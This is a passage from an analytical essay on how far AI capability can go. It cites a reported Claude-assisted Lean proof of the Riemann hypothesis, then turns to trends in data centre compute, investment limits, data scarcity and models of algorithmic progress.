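Mathematics is a much stronger case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein,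 2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed it. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Claude was far ahead of him by the end, according to his account in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Human ability is therefore not an upper limit in mathematics, at least if "ability" means what people have managed to do unaided. The proof is weaker evidence about what people could ever do, because Claude learned from centuries of human mathematics and had a mathematician's help, and people might have found a proof given another century. Speed and persistence still count as ability, though, and AI can gain more of both by using more chips, which a brain can't do.

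The result also does not show how far past the human level AI can go, or whether it will pass that level in every field. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check each step and a model can practise without waiting for real-world results. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and a diplomat gets only one attempt at a negotiation. In such fields, extra thinking may soon add little, because progress depends on information that nobody has yet collected.

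Ho and colleagues also found that models' abilities are uneven. Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that involved images. A single scale of capability, with people at one point on it, doesn't show these differences.

### How hard are the limits?

On one reading of the evidence, AI's limits are loose and investment can overcome them. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, whereas human brain volume took about three million years to triple. Better methods also reduce the need for compute every year, and AI now helps to find them.

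The other reading is that growth this fast must soon reach its own limits. If capacity kept doubling every seven months, the largest data centre would have the capacity of about 40 million H100s in three years. But the largest site on Kiplinger's list of those expected in 2030 has the capacity of 5.1 million. Companies may still add to their plans, and they can train one model across several sites, but the gap is wide. Colossus 2 is also somewhat behind schedule, since Epoch AI had expected in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that it would reach 1.4 million in 2026.

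Money also limits growth. The four largest cloud companies raised their investment by 84% in 2025. Five more years at that rate would take it from $413 billion to $8.7 trillion a year, more than a quarter of what the American economy now produces. Chips are already scarce in some countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

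If compute grows more slowly, better methods may not make up the difference, because finding them takes compute as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to:

research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone, for example by using AI researchers, raises the rate of progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and compute doubles it. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) says that some improved methods bring much of their benefit only in very large training runs, though he expects this to slow progress very little. In the model Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, improvements in methods depend on investment in compute, so slower growth in compute slows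 the growth in AI capabilities proportionally.

Investment seems bound to slow at some point, but that would limit how quickly AI improves more than how capable it can become. Existing computers could already train much larger models. Most recent Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Colossus 2 alone could carry out about 270 times that number in a year. By Ho and colleagues' rule, 270 times the compute would add about 0.94 units of capability, nearly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, even if methods didn't improve.

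A single run on that scale would keep the whole site from other work for a year. It would also need about 16 times as much data, or more than 400 trillion tokens, which is probably more public text than people have written. Data would run short before chips did, unless much of the training was practice on problems whose answers a computer can check.
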